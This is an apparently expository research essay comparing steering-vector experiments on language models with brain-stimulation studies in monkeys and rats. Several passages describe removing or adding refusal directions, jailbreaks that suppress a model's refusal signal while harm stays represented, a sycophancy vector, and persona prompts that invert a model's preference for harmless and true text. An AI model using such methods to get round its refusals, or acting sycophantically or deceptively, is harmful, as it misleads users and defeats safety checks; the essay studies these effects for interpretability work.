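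Xu and colleagues compared steering vectors with two methods that change a layer's weights. With all three methods, the model's leaning towards the target concept followed a similar curve as the intervention grew stronger. This is another reason not to assume that changing a layer's weights reweights considerations, or that changing its bias vector biases the choice.

*Sparks of Rationality* found that, on several tasks, steering only the model's written reasoning had broadly similar effects to steering both the reasoning and the answer. On those tasks, much of the effect must have come through the reasoning rather than from steering the answer directly. This doesn't rule out a response bias, because steering could have pushed the model to state a conclusion in its reasoning and then answer accordingly.

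### A vector that followed the letter

In 2024, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* reported that some vectors worked better when A marked the target answer and others when B did. Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation, which Gao and colleagues used in the experiment with reassigned letters, tests this more systematically. Their main dataset, NormBank, pairs the same behaviour with different contexts. For example, cooking food on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. The researchers used such pairs to build vectors for three changes of judgment (taboo to normal, taboo to expected and normal to expected) in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

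The researchers built the vectors under one assignment of letters and tested them under all five others. In each test, they measured the shift towards the target judgment's original letter and the shift towards the judgment itself under its new letter. The numbers are changes in log-likelihood, the logarithm of an answer's probability, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

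| Meanings of A, B, C | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The old letter had the larger effect under every reassignment. Testing only the original format would not reveal this, because the letter and the meaning coincide there.

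The vectors probably also had some effect on meaning. If a vector only raised the old target letter by 1.5 and lowered the old starting letter by 1.5, the shift towards the meaning would average −1.5 in the two rows where all three letters change their meaning, and zero in the three rows where only two do. Four of the five measured values are clearly higher. The models differed in a larger test, which also varied the order of the options on the page and used X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3 as labels. Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the label (2.2 against 1.5), while the other three did the reverse. In the same test, the vectors tracked the label's index, not its place on the page. A vector that favoured C also favoured Z and 3, though less strongly.

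The effect depended on where in the text the researchers recorded the activity. They normally recorded it just before the answer, when the model has read the options and can prepare to write a letter. When they recorded it at the end of the scenario, before the options appear, the shift towards the old letter fell by 98.3%. But the resulting vector also had little effect on the meaning, so it wasn't useful.

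Gao and colleagues then measured the overlap that the derivation describes. They estimated which directions in the residual stream most affect the scores of the letters, and split each vector into a part within those directions and a remainder. The part within them had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the original shift towards the old letter. The remainder had 84.6% of the squared length and produced 1.0% of the shift. They also built a vector entirely from the model's sensitivity to the letters, without using any contrast between social norms. It moved the choice towards the old letter about twice as far as the original vector did. Most of a steering vector may therefore concern the intended subject while a small part causes nearly all of the measured effect.

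The pairs of contexts also allow a test for reweighting. If steering adds a constant to the log-odds of "expected", the gap between the chef and the engineer stays the same, but if it makes the model give more weight to who is cooking, the gap should widen. There was no sign that the vectors made the models more sensitive to context. Compared with random vectors, steering lowered the share of pairs that the models ranked correctly by about 1.5 percentage points in the original format, and by less than one point in three other formats.

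The researchers partly fixed this by building vectors under all six assignments of the letters and averaging them, which cancels much of the push towards any one letter. The averaged vector followed the meaning more than the label in three of the four models, and nearly as much in the fourth, but it didn't improve the ranking of contexts either. A vector made from just the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected", with no scenario, also pushed models strongly towards the target word. So even a vector that follows the meaning of a label may only bias the model towards answering with that label, without changing how the model evaluates the behaviour.

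On Social Chemistry 101, a set of everyday actions labelled bad, ok or good, steering shifted answers more towards the target judgment than towards its old letter under all five reassignments. The probability of the target judgment rose by between 0.07 and 0.20, while the shift towards the old letter ranged from −0.02 to 0.10. The reason isn't clear, because the task, the dose and the prompts all differed from the NormBank experiment. One possible explanation is that the researchers steered three of the four models at about the middle layer, where the push towards letters on NormBank was much weaker than it was three quarters of the way through. The result shows that a vector built from multiple-choice questions doesn't always push towards a letter.

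The measured effect of steering can also change when the model answers in free text instead of choosing between options. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors on two Llama-2 models. A vector for refusal strongly pushed the models toward the refusing option in multiple-choice questions but didn't increase refusals in free text. A vector for sycophancy, which is agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, made free-text replies more sycophantic but had no reliable positive effect on the choice between options.

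### Judging harm and refusing

Refusal doesn't depend on an option label, so reassigning letters can't show whether a vector changes a model's judgment of a request or just makes it refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates these effects by changing the question.

After the user's last word, a chat model reads a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. When the researchers removed these tokens, models refused far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that refusal often forms at that point. They therefore recorded activity at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last formatting token. The informative cases were the model's mistakes, the harmful requests it accepted and the harmless ones it refused. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activity at the end of the instruction resembled its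 activity on other harmful requests, but by the end of the formatting it resembled its activity on other requests it accepted.

This gave them two directions. The harmfulness direction is the difference between average activity on harmful and harmless instructions at the first position. The refusal direction is the same difference between refused and accepted instructions at the second position. Zhao and colleagues report in their conference slides that the cosine between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. So in the ordinary format, an apparent increase in harm and a push towards refusing led to the same behaviour, as the choice model predicts.

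To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues described what the user wanted and then asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request normally leads to words of refusal, but here it should lead to "Certainly". A vector that makes a request seem more harmful should therefore raise the probability of "Certainly", while one that only promotes words of refusal should raise the probability of "No".

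The two directions had opposite effects when a model was asked whether a request could cause harm. For a user who wanted to make a cake, the unsteered answer was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a user who wanted to make a bomb, the unsteered answer was "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed it to "No". So a vector that makes models refuse dangerous requests led a model to answer that bomb-making could not cause harm. A push towards words such as "No" easily explains this result, which is hard to explain as greater concern about harm.

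The harmfulness direction behaves like an input bias. It can't simply favour the word "Certainly", because in the ordinary format it made the models refuse. Reweighting is also unlikely to explain the cake example, because giving harm more weight has little effect when there is almost no harm to begin with. The simplest explanation is that the vector made the cake seem harmful, which led to both the refusal and the answer to the question.

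It is less certain what the refusal direction pushes towards. In a discussion under the research post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal, because a model that refused would decline to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the effect may be shallower than refusal, and that steering may directly elicit the words models learned to use when refusing. They suggested that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", a steered model might decline in some cases and say something like "No" in others.

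Even without steering, a model can judge a request to be harmful and not refuse it. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, weakened the internal signal for refusal while the signal for harm stayed strong, and the model complied.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) later asked newer models the same kind of reversed question and got less consistent results. Adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5-14B. It also flipped 23% of those from Llama-3.1-8B at first, but in a rerun that matched the vector's size to that of a random control, it flipped none and pushed the replies towards "safe". In that study, the evidence that steering changed the judgment therefore comes only from the Qwen model.

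The models also differed in how separate refusal was from moral judgment. In OLMo-3-7B, removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero and left the accuracy of the model's moral judgments almost unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing it lowered that accuracy from 75% to about 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. A vector labelled "refusal" may therefore change little more than the response in one model but also affect the judgment in another, so researchers need to repeat the test with reversed answers for each model they steer.

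## How neuroscientists read a shifted choice

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they use microstimulation, which passes a small current through an electrode in the brain to activate the neurons near its tip. If the current changes an animal's choice, the animal may have perceived something differently, valued something differently, or become more inclined to make one of the movements it uses to report its choice. In the best-known experiments, the researchers concluded that the current had changed a signal about what the animal was seeing. Their reasons don't depend on anything specific to brains, so we can ask what evidence would support the same conclusion about a steering vector.

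### Shifting a judgment of motion

In the middle temporal area (MT) of the visual cortex, more than 90% of neurons fire most when something moves in a particular direction, called the neuron's preferred direction. Neurons with the same preferred direction are grouped in columns, so a weak current can activate neurons that mostly prefer the same direction.

Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990, *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*) trained rhesus monkeys to judge which way a patch of dots was moving. Each dot soon disappeared and another took its place. A set percentage of the new dots appeared a fixed distance from the old ones in one direction, which looks like movement, and the rest appeared at random. At 100% the whole patch drifted one way, and at 0% every new dot was placed at random. The monkey kept its eyes on a central point while the dots were visible, then chose a direction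 by looking at one of two lights, which stood for opposite directions. It got a drink if it was right.

Before each experiment, the researchers recorded from the neurons at the tip of the electrode to find their preferred direction and their receptive field, the part of the visual scene where motion affects those neurons. They placed the dots in the receptive field and moved them in either the preferred direction or the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, they passed 10 microamps (µA) through the electrode while the dots were visible. In their review of such experiments, *Playing the electric light orchestra*, Cicmil and Krug (2015) point out that the drink depended on the real motion of the dots whether or not the current was on. The monkey therefore had nothing to gain by answering differently on stimulated trials.

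Let c be the percentage of dots that move together, counted as positive for the preferred direction and negative for the opposite one. The probability that the monkey reports the preferred direction rises with c along an S-shaped line called a psychometric curve. Stimulation moved the whole curve sideways, so the monkey reported the preferred direction more often at every strength of motion. In log-odds,

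log-odds of reporting the preferred direction = βc + γ + δS

where S is 1 on stimulated trials and 0 on the others, β is the effect of each extra percent of dots, and γ is the monkey's ordinary leaning. The current adds δ. Real motion could do the same, because adding δ/β percent of dots also raises the log-odds by δ. This lets researchers state the effect of a current as an equivalent amount of motion. In the two examples that Newsome and colleagues show, it was 7.7% and 20.1% of the dots.

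Suppose β is 0.1, γ is zero, and the current has the same effect as 7.7% of the dots moving in the preferred direction. When the dots move randomly, the monkey reports the preferred direction 50% of the time without the current and 68% with it. When 30% of the dots move the opposite way, those figures are 5% and 10%, so the monkey still mostly follows the dots when the motion is strong.

The researchers stimulated 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant effect at 30 of them. At 29 of these, the monkeys' choices shifted towards the site's recorded preferred direction. If the recordings had no bearing on the direction of the shift, the chance of at least 29 matches out of 30 would be about 3 in 100 million. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) later found the same bias in a version of the task where the monkeys could answer as soon as they were ready. The monkeys also chose the preferred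 direction faster when stimulated.

### Why the bias is evidence

In the MT result, the current biases the monkeys' choices by adding a constant to the log-odds. This is good evidence that monkeys use these neurons to judge motion, because the recordings predicted which way the bias would go. So the objection that steering a language model "only added a bias" is not by itself a reason to dismiss the result.

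The current was the same at every site, so whether it pushed the monkey towards "up" or "down" had to depend on which neurons it activated. In one case, the neurons' preferred direction reversed as the electrode moved deeper. The researchers stimulated on both sides of the reversal, at sites only 250 micrometres apart, and the current biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions.

A steering vector is different because the experimenter chooses its direction. If the vector comes from the contrast between answering A and answering B, it may already contain the answer it later produces, so a push towards that answer confirms little. The recordings in MT measured how neurons responded to moving dots, not how the monkey would respond to the current. The "loving" vector has less of this problem than a vector built from multiple-choice answers, because it came from stories in which the model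 had no choice to make.

Neuroscientists also draw a narrower conclusion from MT than people draw from steering. When a current changes a monkey's answer from "down" to "up", nobody infers that the monkey had a suppressed opinion that the dots were moving up. That would correspond to the third step of the inference about the paintings, which takes the original answer to show that one value prevailed over another.

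Signals for opposite directions may well compete in this task, but the evidence for this comes from recordings. Newsome and colleagues imagined an observer who compares the response of one neuron with that of an "antineuron" that prefers the opposite direction, and picks the larger. They calculated how much motion this observer would need to be right 82% of the time. For 76% of the 60 neurons they tested, this amount was within a factor of two of what the monkey needed. They also found that damage to MT made monkeys worse at judging motion without affecting their ability to see stationary patterns. The case for MT's role in judging motion thus combines evidence from recordings, damage and electrical stimulation.

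### Controls for a push towards the answer

The monkey always answered by moving its eyes, so the current might have produced a response bias by pulling its gaze towards one of the lights. Two features of the original experiments count against this. The preferred directions and receptive fields varied widely across sites, and no particular eye movement went with a particular direction of motion. Also, when the researchers moved the dots outside the receptive field of the stimulated neurons, the effect shrank greatly or disappeared. A current that pulled the eyes towards a light should have worked wherever the dots were.

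*Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* (DeAngelis and Newsome, 2004) provides a more exact control. Many MT neurons respond to depth as well as direction. They are sensitive to binocular disparity, the small difference between an object's positions in the two eyes' views. The monkeys still had to judge only the direction of the dots, so depth was irrelevant to the correct answer.

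At one site, the neurons responded best to dots slightly behind the plane on which the monkey fixed its eyes. With the dots at that depth, the current had an effect equivalent to 17% of the dots. The researchers then moved the dots to a depth that the neurons responded to weakly, and the effect disappeared. When they moved the dots back, it returned to 17%. Because the electrode, the current and the meanings of the eye movements stayed the same throughout, a constant push towards one answer can't explain why the effect changed with the depth of the dots.

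The results at most sites were less clear. Among the 65 sites where stimulation worked at one or both depths, the more selective the neurons were for depth, the more the effect tended to depend on the depth of the dots, but the correlation was only 0.37. DeAngelis and Newsome also kept the depth fixed within each block of trials, so the monkeys could have learned to rely on whichever neurons suited that block. That would still be a change in which motion signals the monkeys used, not a direct effect of the electrical current on their eyes.

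Another control is to change the question the animal has to answer. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* describes a site in a neighbouring area where neurons preferred both clockwise rotation and rightward movement of the scene. Stimulation there made the monkey answer "clockwise" more often when the scene rotated and "rightward" more often when it slid sideways, so the preferences recorded at one site predicted the effect on two different judgments. Similarly, researchers can ask a language model whether a request could cause harm, in addition to watching whether it refuses.

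*A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* uses two transparent sheets of dots that move in opposite directions at different depths and together look like a rotating cylinder. Leftward and rightward motion are both always present, so a signal for rightward motion alone shouldn't change which way the cylinder seems to turn, but a signal for near, rightward motion should. Cicmil and Krug count this among the successful experiments, with the monkeys' judgments shifting towards the combination of direction and depth that the stimulated neurons preferred.

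These controls are necessary because the equivalent amount of motion measures the size of a shift but doesn't show whether the shift came from a signal about the dots. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) stimulated sites in the lateral intraparietal area where neurons stay active while a monkey remembers where it is about to look. In the motion task, stimulation increased choices of the target to which those neurons responded, and made those choices faster. This effect is closer to a response bias, although the current may also have changed the monkey's running total of the evidence.

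### When stimulation has no effect

DeAngelis and Newsome also found that stimulating a site strongly selective for direction can fail to affect judgments of direction, which matters for interpreting negative results. They stimulated 102 such sites, showing the dots at the depth that suited each site. One site that was weakly selective for depth gave a very large effect, equal to 38.7% of the dots, while another that was strongly selective for depth gave none. In two of the three monkeys, the more selective a site was for depth, the less stimulating it tended to affect judgments of direction (correlations of −0.69 and −0.52). The third monkey showed no such relationship.

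The depth-selective neurons did not seem to carry worse information about direction, since selectivity for depth was unrelated to selectivity for direction in a separate sample of 571 recordings. The current could also affect choices at depth-selective sites, which had the larger effects when one of the two monkeys with this pattern later judged depth instead of direction. DeAngelis and Newsome think these two monkeys had learned to rely on neurons that respond well at any depth, which is an easy way to cope with a depth that keeps changing between blocks. The third monkey seems to have used both kinds of neuron, and it needed less motion to answer correctly.

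So a group of neurons can encode exactly what the task tests and still not influence the answer. In another example from Cicmil and Krug, MT neurons affected judgments of large differences in depth but not of fine ones, even though some of these neurons were sensitive enough for the fine task. They add that researchers publish fewer negative results, which makes the match between what neurons encode and what stimulation does look more reliable than it is.

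For language models, this means that when steering a unit doesn't change the model's answer, the result is weak evidence that the unit doesn't represent kindness. The unit may represent kindness even if the model doesn't use it to answer that particular question.

### What stimulated patients experience

A monkey that looks at the "up" light may have seen upward motion, or it may only have become more inclined to answer "up". Human patients can describe what they see. In *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex*, Rauschecker, Dastjerdi and colleagues (2011) studied three people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of the brain while doctors looked for the source of their seizures. The researchers used brain imaging to find the area that responded more to moving than to still images, then compared its location with the electrodes' locations.

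In two patients, a pair of electrodes lay over this area. Stimulation there produced illusory motion in 24 of 26 trials. Stimulation at neighbouring pairs, where only one of the two electrodes overlapped the area, produced it in 7 of 18 trials. More than 100 trials at other sites produced no illusory motion, and neither did 6 sham trials with no current. The third patient had electrodes near the area but not over it, and reported no motion.

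One patient saw the whole scene jump to the left. The other saw things vibrate in the upper right of his view, such as the corner of the experimenter's face. When he closed his eyes and imagined an object he had just seen, it vibrated too. The researchers asked these patients open questions, such as whether they had seen, heard or felt anything strange, rather than having them choose between two lights. A bias towards one answer is therefore a poor explanation of what they said.

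The reports show that stimulating this area can change what someone experiences, but not that the monkeys had similar illusions. The patients received between 1 and 12 milliamps, at least a hundred times the current in the original monkey experiments, and each electrode lay over roughly half a million neurons. Rauschecker and colleagues think the current may even have blocked the neurons beneath it while activating areas connected to them. They also hadn't measured the neurons' preferred directions, and they say the content of the illusions would have been hard to predict. The reports are therefore weaker evidence of what the neurons encode than a monkey's shifted curve is, although they provide more information about experience.

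A steered language model can also generate reports about its own state, but a vector that changes its answers can change these reports in the same way. The reports therefore don't provide the independent evidence that a patient's reports do.

### Raising the value of an offer

Unlike a judgment about motion, a preference between two drinks has no correct answer. In the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, the firing of some neurons varies with how much the monkey values a particular drink on offer. Researchers can't copy the MT experiment directly here because neurons for different drinks are mixed together, so a current will activate neurons for both.

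Ballesta, Shi and colleagues found a way to predict the bias anyway in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (2020). These neurons adapt to the range of values on offer in a session. The neurons for a drink use the same range of firing rates whether its value varies a little or a lot, so when the value varies more, each extra spike stands for a larger amount of it.

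Let ΔV_A and ΔV_B be the ranges of value for drinks A and B, and suppose that the current raises firing by a fraction f of the neurons' full range. To the rest of the brain, A should then seem better by f·ΔV_A and B by f·ΔV_B. If the current reaches equal numbers of both kinds of neuron, the net advantage to B is

f·ΔV_B − f·ΔV_A = f·(ΔV_B − ΔV_A)

With f = 0.05 and ranges of 4 and 10, A gains 0.2 and B gains 0.5, so choices should shift towards B. In general, the current should shift choices towards whichever drink has the wider range of values.

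The researchers tested this in 97 sessions with two monkeys. Both offers appeared together for one second, and on about half the trials they applied a 50 µA current during that second. As predicted, the shift in choice followed the difference between the two ranges in each monkey. The correlation across sessions was modest, at about 0.34, but one of the controls makes it more convincing. In 33 cases, the researchers left the electrode in place and ran two sessions with the same drinks but different ranges. The bias tended to change as the theory predicted, which a fixed preference for one drink or one side would not explain.

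The current might instead have made the monkeys fall back on the drink they usually chose, which was often the one with the wider range. To test this, the researchers looked only at sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two drinks about equally often, and the relationship was still there. The monkeys also generally responded faster with the current on, as they normally do when the drink they choose is worth more to them.

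This is an input bias on a represented value, and it is the closest result in neuroscience to what people hope to show with a steering vector. The current raised the values of both drinks, and it changed the choice only because it raised one more than the other. An observer who saw only the changed choice might have concluded that the electrode was stimulating neurons specific to the chosen drink.

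### Disrupting the choice

In the other 2020 experiment, the monkeys saw the two offers one after the other and received stronger currents, of at least 100 µA. When the current flowed during the first offer (29 sessions), the monkeys chose the second offer more often. When it flowed during the second offer (25 sessions), they chose the first more often, and their choices became more random. These effects faded at lower currents.

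Ballesta and colleagues interpret the shift as interference with the valuation of whichever offer was on the screen. Neurons for the visible drink may already be firing so strongly that the current adds less to them than to the neurons for the other drink. If so, this shift is also an input bias. The extra randomness is disruption. It appeared only with stimulation during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two, so the current seemed to have disturbed the comparison.

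However, a strong current can spread into nearby nerve fibres and affect other parts of the brain. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa therefore repeated the experiment with only 5–15 µA in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022). The current made choices more random when applied during the second offer (42 sessions), but not during the first (49 sessions). When it was applied during the second offer, the relative value of the drinks and the monkeys' leaning towards the first or second offer stayed about the same.

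A monkey's choices can become more random simply because it has lost interest or started to pick the same side every time. The researchers checked for this and found that the current didn't increase errors, change response times, strengthen any preference for one side, or make the monkeys more likely to repeat their previous choice.

In the choice model for harm and benefit, disruption shrinks both weights towards zero. Noisier values would produce the same curve, so the curve alone can't show that the current disrupted the comparison. The evidence for that is the timing. A current that made values noisier should also have had an effect during the first offer, when the monkey was already valuing that offer. However, a current during the second offer might have disturbed the monkey's memory of the first. Either way, the current made choices more random without favouring either drink.

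### Changing how much punishment counts

None of these experiments changed how much one consideration counts against another. The best examples of that kind of change come from the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Amemori and Graybiel (2012) offered monkeys food together with an unpleasant puff of air to the face. The monkeys could see how much food and how strong a puff they would get, and could accept both or turn the offer down. In one part of this region, neurons that fired more for worse offers outnumbered those that fired more for better ones, and stimulating that part made the monkeys turn down more offers.

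Let R be the amount of food and P the strength of the puff. The additive choice model gives

log-odds of accepting = wR·R − wP·P + b

Stimulation changed the ratio wP/wR, the extra food the monkey demands for each extra unit of punishment, so it reweighted punishment relative to food. A general reluctance would only have lowered b. The researchers could detect the reweighting only because they varied the food and the puff separately.

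The effect was localised within the region, so it depended on which neurons the current reached. A later study by Amemori and colleagues (2024) examined how cingulate stimulation affects the wider network of frontal areas that the region belongs to.

The change in choices also continued after the stimulation stopped. If researchers mixed stimulated and unstimulated trials, a lasting effect would carry over into the unstimulated ones and make the difference look too small. They therefore have to compare longer blocks of trials, where tiredness or a growing dislike of the puffs could account for part of the change.

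The term wP·P grows by half whether stimulation makes every puff seem 50% stronger or makes the monkey give 50% more weight to puffs of the same apparent strength. Researchers can use the monkey's choices to distinguish a change of weight from a constant addition to P, but not from a proportional exaggeration of P, however many trials they run. To make that second distinction, they would have to record from neurons that represent the puff and see whether their activity had grown.

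### The same controls for a steering vector

Each kind of shift has its own counterpart in a steering experiment.

| Kind of shift | Example in the brain | What a steering study would need |
|---|---|---|
| Response bias | Lateral intraparietal area: more choices of one target | New labels, and a new question to which the same judgment gives a different answer |
| Input bias | MT: motion signal; orbitofrontal cortex at 50 µA: value of offers | A direction of shift predicted from unsteered activity, and cases where the prediction is no effect or a reversal |
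| Reweighting | Anterior cingulate cortex: punishment against reward | Separate variation of both considerations, and a check on whether steering exaggerates either one |
| Disruption | Orbitofrontal cortex at 5–15 µA: more random choices | A measure of how steeply choices follow the content, with random vectors for comparison |

Some of this is easier in a model than in a monkey, because researchers can give a model the identical prompt with and without steering, starting from the same state each time. A monkey starts each trial having just done another one. A vector's effect ends with the run unless the steered text stays in the conversation, where the model reads it and may continue in a similar way after the steering stops. To measure the effect of the vector alone, researchers should therefore start a new conversation for each question.

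The effect of steering can also be expressed as an equivalent amount of harm, just as the effect of a current can be expressed as an equivalent amount of motion. In the earlier example, a request with a harm of 4 had a 31% chance of refusal, and steering that added 2 to the harm raised it to 69%. An unsteered request with a harm of 6 and the same benefit would also have a 69% chance. A researcher could therefore write a series of requests that differ only in how harmful they are, and report how many steps along the series would have the same effect as the vector. This is easier to interpret than a dose, which depends on the length of the vector. But a push of 1.6 towards refusing, without any change in the harm, would also be equivalent to two steps, just as a current that only pulled the monkey's gaze towards one light would have an equivalent in dots.

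To tell whether a vector changes an option's value or pushes the response, a study could borrow the idea of a receptive field and apply the vector only to the words that describe one of two options. Sofroniew and colleagues did something similar. They steered on the descriptions of half the activities, and the model ranked those activities higher. If the vector raises the value of whatever it is applied to, moving it to the other option should reverse the shift. Applying it to both options should produce roughly no shift, unless the model values one option on a more sensitive scale, as the monkeys did with drinks. If the answer shifts in the same direction wherever the vector is applied, the vector is more likely to be pushing the response.

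The number of successful predictions is the hardest part of the MT result to reproduce with steering. A steering paper often reports on one vector, or on a few that the researchers built to produce the behaviours they then measured. To match the MT result more closely, researchers could take thirty learned features, record which unsteered texts activate each one, and write down which answer each should favour before amplifying any of them. If 29 of the 30 then moved the answer as predicted, and the predictions still held under new labels and new questions, it would be hard to argue that the vectors had merely added a constant to an answer. The predictions would still depend on how well the recordings showed what activates each feature, and a feature that is active on kind replies may also be active on many other texts.

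## What the amplified unit carries

Suppose a steering vector has passed every test for response bias. Its effect survives new labels and reversed questions, and it favours whichever option researchers apply it to. They can conclude that the vector changes something the model takes into account when it chooses, but not that it changes kindness, even if they built it from stories about affectionate people and it produces kind replies. Researchers studying rats faced the same difficulty when an electrode that made the animals eat seemed, for years, to make them hungry.

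### An electrode that made rats eat

An electric current in the lateral hypothalamus, near the base of the brain, can make a rat that has eaten its fill start eating again within a few seconds. The rat usually stops when the current does. Many psychologists in the 1950s and 1960s, following Neal Miller, concluded that the current produced hunger.

*Electrically elicited behavior in the rat* (Chisholm, 1971) reviews several kinds of evidence that the current did more than trigger chewing. Well-fed but slightly thirsty rats left a water tube during stimulation and performed a response they had learned for getting food. A stimulated rat that drank sugar solution would not drink plain water or salt solution. Rats tolerated more bitter quinine in their milk if they had gone longer without food, and also if the current was stronger. Rats that learned under stimulation which bar delivered food pressed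 the correct bar later, after 48 hours without food.

Most of these tests measured how stimulated rats behaved towards food. For *Modification of motivated behavior elicited by electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus* (1968), Elliot Valenstein, Verne Cox and Jan Kakolewski put rats in a chamber with food pellets, a water bottle and a wooden wedge. Each rat came to eat, drink or gnaw reliably when the current flowed. The researchers then removed the object the rat had been using and left the current unchanged. According to Chisholm, they could always shift the rat to one of the other objects, and the new behaviour became as reliable as the old one.

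Defenders of specific drives could reply that the electrode reached several circuits at once, as a current in the orbitofrontal cortex reaches neurons for both drinks, so that the thirst circuit controlled the rat once the food was removed. But if separate circuits lie side by side, the electrode's position should help predict the behaviour. Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski (1970) argue in *Reexamination of the role of the hypothalamus in motivation* that the region is much less specialised than that, and Chisholm reports that position within it did not predict what a rat would do. When a rat had a working electrode on each side of the brain, both usually evoked the same behaviour. In MT, by contrast, moving the electrode a tiny distance could reverse the effect.

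Chisholm objected that the training might have taught the rats to associate the current with eating or drinking. If a rat did nothing consistent at first, Valenstein's group left it overnight with 30 seconds of current every five minutes for 12 hours, and rats eat and drink at night anyway. In other laboratories, stimulation made animals attack within the first few trials, without any such schedule. But simple association doesn't explain the results. Hungry rats that ate during and between stimulations were as likely to end up drinking in response to the current as eating. Chisholm also had rats practise drinking under the current, but this didn't determine which behaviour emerged. Once a behaviour was established, though, rats with more practice were slower to switch.

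Hunger also doesn't explain why rats liked the current. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every animal that ate under stimulation also stimulated itself at a high rate. If the current made rats hungry, they were working to become hungry, which would be odd. Chisholm found that rats pressed a bar for stimulation more often when the food, water or wood was available. The current seemed to make acting on the object more rewarding.

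In 1991, Kent Berridge and Valenstein watched the rats' faces to test whether the stimulation made food taste better. Rats lick and stick out their tongues at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so their reactions measure enjoyment independently of how much they eat. Stimulation that made rats eat more didn't increase their positive reactions to sugar, and if anything it increased the negative ones. Berridge's later work describes this as wanting without liking.

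"Eating" therefore accurately describes what the current first did, but it is a poor name for what the current changed. That was probably something broader, such as the pull of whatever object was available. *On the neural computation of utility* points out that nobody expects a probe pulsing current into a computer's processor to inject meaningful data, and therefore asks of the stimulated rat, "what natural signal does it mimic?" The same question applies to a steering vector.

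### A direction that controls the choice of task

The best candidate for a general signal of this kind in a language model is the preference vector of Gilg and colleagues. They drew pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks, which included ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests, and had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which task of each pair to carry out. From the choices they fitted a utility for each task, using the method that Mazeika and colleagues applied to outcomes. They then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the residual stream at the end of each request:

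predicted utility = w·x + b

Here x is the model's activity, b is a constant, and the list of weights w is the preference vector. Gilg and colleagues count this vector as an evaluative representation if it predicts what the model prefers, changes when the model's preferences change, and controls the model's choices when they steer with it.

The probe predicted preferences well. Its predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen, and the correlation stayed above 0.83 in both when the tasks came from topics absent from its training data. Another probe, which was trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model and might have relied only on subject matter, did worse.

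To see whether the vector tracks changes in preference, the researchers told the models things like "You adore cheese" and measured how each task's score changed. These changes had a correlation of about 0.95 with the changes in the models' choices. The researchers also set preferences against each other by telling a model that it loved cheese but found maths tedious, then offering it a maths problem about cheese. The scores still followed the choices (0.88), although the instructions didn't specify how to weigh the two preferences.

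The test with an evil persona is harder to explain by subject matter. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites on the same topics, added a reply that carried out each request, and measured the score at the end of the reply. With no persona prompt, the score from Gemma's activity was 4.52 points lower for the harmful versions than for the harmless ones. When a prompt cast the model as a man who delights in cruelty, it was 1.15 points higher. With the probe on text embeddings, the harmful versions scored lower both times, by 3.23 points without the persona and 1.01 with it. The gap reversed cleanly only in Gemma at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen, it shrank towards zero without crossing it.

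For the steering test, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other, at layer 23 of Gemma. They tested 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. The probability that the model chose the task with the added vector rose from about 1% at a dose of −0.06 to about 99% at +0.06, while random directions of the same size had no effect. They chose this range of doses after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but an effect this large hardly depends on them.

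The effect follows the steered task into either position, so it is an input bias on something about the task, not a push towards a letter. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on salience, in which steering makes a task more noticeable instead of more attractive. Asking which task the model would rather skip would help distinguish the two. The model should name the steered task less often if the vector makes it attractive, and more often if the vector only makes it noticeable.

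### What else the preference vector does

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones. Gilg and colleagues tested 500 of each, all about facts the models knew. The average scores differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. When a prompt cast Gemma as a compulsive liar, the difference reversed to −1.84. The vector may still be tracking preference, if an honest assistant prefers true statements and a liar prefers false ones. Or it may track whether a text fits what the current character would say. These explanations are hard to separate because characters tend to like what fits them.

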